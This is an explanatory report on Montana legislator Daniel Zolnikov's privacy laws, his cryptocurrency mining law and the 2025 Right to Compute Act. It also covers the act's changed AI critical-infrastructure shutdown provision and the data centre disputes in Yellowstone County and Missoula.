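In his first session, in 2013, Zolnikov had a "black helicopter award" on his desk, a joke comparing his worries about surveillance to a conspiracy theory. By 2025 he belonged to what members call the privacy caucus, an informal group of a few legislators from both parties who share draft bills, suggest changes and sometimes sign on as co-sponsors. Murphy found that its members laugh a little at the name.

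They include Katie Sullivan, the House Democratic leader in 2025, and Kenneth Bogner, a Republican and then the Senate's president pro tempore. Both co-sponsored SB 384, as did two Democratic senators, Ellie Boldman and Shane Morigeau. The members also sponsor their own privacy bills. In 2025 Bogner passed one restricting remote "kill switches" that can disable a car or an electronic device.

Sullivan told Murphy that 20 years ago Montanans would have rejected street cameras that could recognise their faces, and that given what had happened since, "Maybe Daniel's got something up his sleeve." Bogner said people had become more willing to question what was coming. Morigeau, who advised on SB 384, told Politico that Zolnikov was smart enough to catch changes meant to undermine a bill. All three are allies of Zolnikov, and the Senate had passed the damaging changes to SB 384 before he caught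 them.

### Are they the strongest laws?

Zolnikov's claims for SB 384 are fairly careful. He told Montana Talks that it was "one of" the strongest consumer privacy laws in the nation, and told the Vermont committee that it was the strongest in a Republican state, at least when it passed. *Montana Legislature Passes Consumer Data Privacy Bill* (2023), a post on Byte Back, a law firm's privacy blog, supports both claims. It listed Montana with California, Colorado and Connecticut as the states with the strongest laws so far, and noted that no other Republican-controlled legislature had required companies to honour a universal opt-out.

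Byte Back also credited Montana with adjusting its threshold for a small population, though the adjustment was modest. Montana's threshold of 50,000 people was more than 4% of its residents, while Virginia's 100,000 is a little over 1%. Montana's 2025 threshold is still about 2%.

Other states soon passed stronger laws. *State of Privacy 2025* (2025), a report by the advocacy groups EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, scored 19 state laws out of 100 and ranked Montana's tenth, with 20 points and a D. California came first with 69 and Maryland second. Connecticut's law, on which Montana's was modeled, scored 22. No state received an A, because the groups gave the most points for strict limits on data collection, strong enforcement by attorneys general and a right to sue, which few states have. The groups graded Montana's law before SB 297 strengthened it.

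The scores support Zolnikov's comparison with other Republican states in 2023. Texas got 15 points, Indiana 11, Utah and Tennessee 6 each, and Iowa 4. New Hampshire, where Republicans also controlled the legislature, overtook Montana in 2024 with 22. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, called Montana's law "relatively strong" in *The Tech Industry Playbook* (2025) and credited Zolnikov's resistance to the industry.

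Zolnikov has called SB 351 the nation's strongest DNA ownership law, with "nothing like" it elsewhere. When it passed, the EFF praised Montana's decade of innovative privacy laws, but that praise did not rank Montana against other states.

The law firm Miller Nash, in *The State of State Privacy Laws* (2025), judged the 2025 amendments substantial and many of them novel when they passed. Eight other states amended their privacy laws that year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2025), and by June 2026 Byte Back counted more than 20 states with comprehensive laws. Zolnikov had urged Vermont's legislators to go further than he had, telling them that if a Republican state cared more about its consumers' data than Vermont did, "then we have a problem."

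## From cryptocurrency mining to the Right to Compute Act

Zolnikov's consumer privacy laws restrict companies that process data. Over the same years, he sponsored two laws that protect such companies from government. The 2023 right-to-mine law was for cryptocurrency miners, and the 2025 Right to Compute Act covers almost anyone who owns or uses a computer.

### The right-to-mine law

Computers around the world compete to add each new batch of Bitcoin transactions to a shared record, the blockchain, and the winner earns new coins. This work, called mining, uses a lot of electricity, and the cooling fans can be loud enough to bother neighbours. In Blockworks' *Montana Crypto Mining Bill Passes House, Headed to Governor's Desk*, Zolnikov said that miners faced "discrimination at the local level" in Montana and in states such as North Carolina. He expected his bill, SB 178, to bring rural jobs.

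Gianforte signed it on 2 May 2023, according to CoinGeek's *Montana bill backing digital currency miners inked into law*. Under the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 178* (2023), a city or county may not:

- impose requirements on a mining business that it does not also impose on data centres;
- keep a mining business out of an area zoned for industry;
- stop people from mining at home, except through existing noise rules.

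A mining business that was already running when the law took effect can keep operating even if the zoning changes. The law also stops state and local governments from adding a tax to a payment just because it's in cryptocurrency.

The electricity clause gives miners limited protection. The Public Service Commission, which Zolnikov had tried to join in 2020, may not set "unduly discriminatory" rates for miners. But a rate is discriminatory only if it differs substantially from what similar industrial users nearby pay, after accounting for the cost of service. If a mine needs a new substation, the commission can still let the utility charge the miner more. The definition of home mining is broad, covering any operation under one megawatt in a residential area. One megawatt is roughly the average demand of several hundred houses.

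SB 178 entitled miners to the same treatment as data centres but did not protect data centres themselves, so a city could restrict both outside industrial areas. Zolnikov's next bill extended protection to data centres and nearly all other computing.

### The Frontier Institute and its allies

SB 212, the Right to Compute Act, came out of the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana. Zolnikov, who sponsored the bill, sits on the institute's board, as Pluribus News reported in 2025. The legislature's staff assigned a drafter to the bill on 23 September 2024, well before the session, according to LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025).

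New Hampshire legislators had also proposed a right to compute, as an amendment to the state constitution, but their proposal made less progress than Montana's. Keith Ammon, a New Hampshire representative, congratulated Zolnikov on being first and said he expected other states to follow, according to westernmt.news. Arizona passed a narrower law in the same month as Montana. It only stops local governments from restricting the use of computing power at a person's home.

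The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state legislators, later adopted a model essentially identical to Montana's act, according to *'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year*, from the R Street Institute, a market-oriented think tank in Washington. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at R Street, said he had argued for a right to compute "in a broad sense" for 34 years but had no part in writing the original bill. In October 2025 the Abundance Institute, which campaigns for access to new technology, wrote to Ohio legislators supporting a Right to Compute Act there (*Support for H.B. 392*, 2025). Kendall Cotton, the Frontier Institute's founder, was still promoting Montana's act to other states in March 2026, on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Cotton, 2026).

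The institute also called another of Zolnikov's 2025 bills a "win for digital freedom". That bill let corporations built around blockchain tokens organise under Montana law, with some consumer protections. Legislators sent it to the governor.

### Passage in 2025

Zolnikov introduced SB 212 on 24 January 2025 as its only sponsor. The Senate Energy, Technology and Federal Relations Committee heard it on 30 January and approved an amended version 13 to 0 on 25 February. The full Senate passed it 50 to 0 on 28 February and again on 1 March. After a hearing on 13 March, the House Business and Labor Committee approved it 20 to 0 on 21 March.

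The agreement between the parties then broke down. *Senate Bill 212* (Olness and Dietrich, 2025) gives the party split for each vote. On 27 March the House backed the bill 61 to 39, with all 58 Republicans in favour and 39 of the 42 Democrats against. All eight Democrats on the House committee had voted for it six days earlier, so at least five of them switched sides, even though the House had not amended the bill in between. The final vote on 28 March was 61 to 38. Gianforte signed the bill on 16 April, and it took effect immediately.

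### The test for government restrictions

The main rule, now in the Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), is that government actions that restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

This wording closely follows strict scrutiny, the test that American courts apply to laws restricting free speech. The test puts the burden of proof on the government and is very hard to satisfy, as MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) explains. Courts usually ask only whether zoning and business regulations have a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose, so the act makes rules about computers much harder to defend in court.

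The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) defines its terms very broadly. Computational resources are any tools or infrastructure, digital or analogue, that help to process, store or send information, so a phone, a spreadsheet and a data centre all qualify. Government actions include state, county and city laws, ordinances, permits and administrative practices. The act does not override federal law.

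It names four interests that count as compelling:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes;
- preventing or stopping common law nuisances from data centres.

A common law nuisance is an unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land, such as constant noise. If a town limits how much noise a data centre may make at its property line, it does not have to prove that preventing a nuisance is a compelling interest, because the act already lists it as one. The town still has to show that the limit is necessary and no broader than needed, which it probably can. A ban on all data centres, including quiet ones, would be much harder to defend. Governments can argue for interests outside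 the list, but a town worried about water supplies or electricity prices would have to persuade a court that those interests are compelling.

The wording also leaves some doubt about when the test applies. The rule describes restrictions on computing with the clause "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". If the clause describes all such restrictions, every one must pass the test. If it is a condition, someone challenging a restriction must first prove that it infringes those rights, and the act adds much less to the protection the state constitution already gives. The legislature's findings support the broad reading, since they apply the test to "any restrictions".

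Taken literally, the broad reading would cover Zolnikov's own privacy laws, which restrict how companies use computers to process people's data, and privacy is not one of the four listed interests. But because the act is an ordinary statute, a court would probably not strike down another state law for conflicting with it, and would be more likely to follow the more specific of the two. A future legislature could also repeal the act or make exceptions to it, which it could not do to a constitutional amendment like the one proposed in New Hampshire. The act limits cities, counties and state agencies much more firmly, because they cannot change it.

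Two changes to the bill before it passed favoured the government. The version Zolnikov introduced accepted only compelling interests "in public health or safety", and it listed fees among the government actions that had to pass the test. The enacted version omits both that restriction and the reference to fees.

### AI in critical infrastructure

The second part of the act began as a fairly strong safety rule. The bill as introduced required that a human be able to take back control of critical infrastructure from an AI system. This part of the act applies to the "deployer", the organisation using the system.

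| Subject | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI system that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure | Only systems that make, or are a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision" |
| Shutdown | The deployer must be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Backup | A plan for running the facility without the AI | No specific requirement |
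| Testing | Annual review, and testing of the plan | No requirement |
| Risk management policy | Required, and must include the backup plan | Required after deployment; must be reasonable and consider a recognised framework |

If an AI system set the chlorine dose at a waterworks, the original bill would have required the operator to have a way to switch the system off and treat the water without it, and to test that backup plan. The act instead requires a reasonable written policy, and a plan that meets federal requirements is enough. The operator can write the policy after the system is running, with no deadline. The act does not name an agency to check the policy or set a penalty for not having one.

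Even this duty applies to few systems. Montana law lists 22 kinds of critical infrastructure, including power plants, water systems and telecommunications networks, but MultiState points out that the act never defines "consequential decision". The act exempts systems that perform narrow procedural tasks and chatbots whose terms of use prohibit unlawful content.

Zolnikov requested the change himself. His name is on the Montana Legislature's copy of the committee amendment, which replaces the shutdown rule with the risk management policy and includes no explanation. The bill's short title was never updated, so LegiScan still lists the act as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

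### Zolnikov's views on AI

Zolnikov sees AI as one more tool that people have a right to use. "The right to compute is basically the right to use technology," he told Murphy, and he compared computers to vehicles and the printing press. He said there seemed to be many laws on 21st-century technology, which was a problem because "those are today's tools".

Zolnikov told Murphy that he was aware of AI's power, but that legislation should not seek to prohibit it, which he had seen other states try to do. "That's not how an innovative nation works," he said. He told Pluribus News that there had been "a lot of very bad AI legislation" and that most states were going in the wrong direction because of "fear-mongering", with results that were unfair to business.

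He also objects to government control. When the act passed, he said governments in America and abroad were trying to crack down on individual freedom and take control of modern technology. "Montana is doing the opposite by protecting freedom and restraining the government," he said.

Zolnikov does not oppose all regulation of new technology. He told Pluribus News that legislators should look at how a coming technology could be harmful or beneficial and "redirect it so that it's beneficial". His neural data law is an example. According to the preamble to SB 212, industry leaders also fear that some uses of powerful computers "may pose a high risk to public health and safety".

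His claim that Montana "went the opposite way of most states" is only partly right. No other state had passed such a law, but Montana's legislators introduced 48 bills on AI in 2025 and passed several that restrict it, including rules on election deepfakes, the use of AI to copy a person's likeness, and the government's own use of AI.

### Yellowstone County and the Quantica data centre

The act's first serious test came from data centres. In August 2025, four months after the act took effect, Quantica Infrastructure proposed a 5,000-acre data centre at Broadview, in Zolnikov's home county of Yellowstone. Residents who were worried about water and electricity rates filled county commission meetings. Vanderby (2026) reported in *How Montana's 'Right to Compute Act' stymies data center regulation* that more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require that two thirds of county voters approve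 any data centre.

County officials were unsure whether they could regulate the project. "We don't know what we have the power to do," Mark Morse, who chairs the commission, told Vanderby in September 2026. His uncertainty is understandable, because the act clearly lets the county deal with noise and other nuisances, but residents complained mainly about water and electricity. Requiring a two-thirds vote on every data centre, whatever its size or effects, would also be hard to defend as narrowly tailored.

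The commissioners have gone to court twice over citizens' initiatives. In July 2026 they asked a judge whether an initiative on allowing data centres was legal under Montana law (Molaschi and Olson, 2026, *Yellowstone County asks judge to weigh in on legality of data-center initiative*). In October they sued over a new initiative that would make the county immediately disclose its employees' communications with anyone in the data centre industry. The county thinks the wording is legally defective (Tollefson, 2026, *Yellowstone County sues over initiative aimed at Quantica data center*).

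Missoula County's commissioners adopted a year-long moratorium on new AI data centres on 9 July 2026, with unanimous support from the public, according to *Missoula County commissioners adopt zoning moratorium for AI data centers* (Volheim, 2026).

### CubCloud AI's lawsuit against Missoula

The city of Missoula already restricted data centres, but its zoning rules allowed computing equipment that took up less than half of a building. CubCloud AI, a local company, complied because its computers took up about 20% of its space, according to MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026). In October 2026 the city council closed what its staff called a "loophole". The new ordinance defines a data centre by how it uses its equipment instead of by floor area, and is meant to keep data centres from expanding within the city, according to Weiss's *Missoula AI company sues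 city over data center regulations* (2026).

CubCloud sued on 4 November, arguing that the ordinance stops it from expanding and violates the Right to Compute Act. The Goldwater Institute, an Arizona think tank, represents CubCloud through the Frontier Institute's Big Sky Legal Project. The group that produced the bill is also helping to enforce it.

Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute said the city was targeting data centres because it "considers them the wrong type of business". He argued that a rule broad enough to cover CubCloud could not be narrowly tailored to prevent noise, light or pollution (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). City attorney Ryan Sudbury said the city would defend the ordinance if CubCloud served it with the lawsuit. As of 10 November, the city had not responded in court.

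Roland's argument is strong if the test applies, because the new definition does not depend on whether a data centre bothers anyone. The city could reply that floor area is a poor measure, since a small room of modern AI chips can use more power than a large room of older computers. That would justify replacing the old rule, but not necessarily with one this broad. The city's better defence may be that the test does not apply, because ordinary zoning does not infringe anyone's fundamental rights. The court would then have to decide what the act's unclear clause means.

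Kristen Jordan, a member of the city council, is preparing a two-year moratorium on data centres in heavy industrial zones. A Bitcoin miner might have an easier case against it than an AI company, because Zolnikov's 2023 law expressly bars cities from keeping mining businesses out of industrial areas. An AI company would have to rely on the more general test in his 2025 act.
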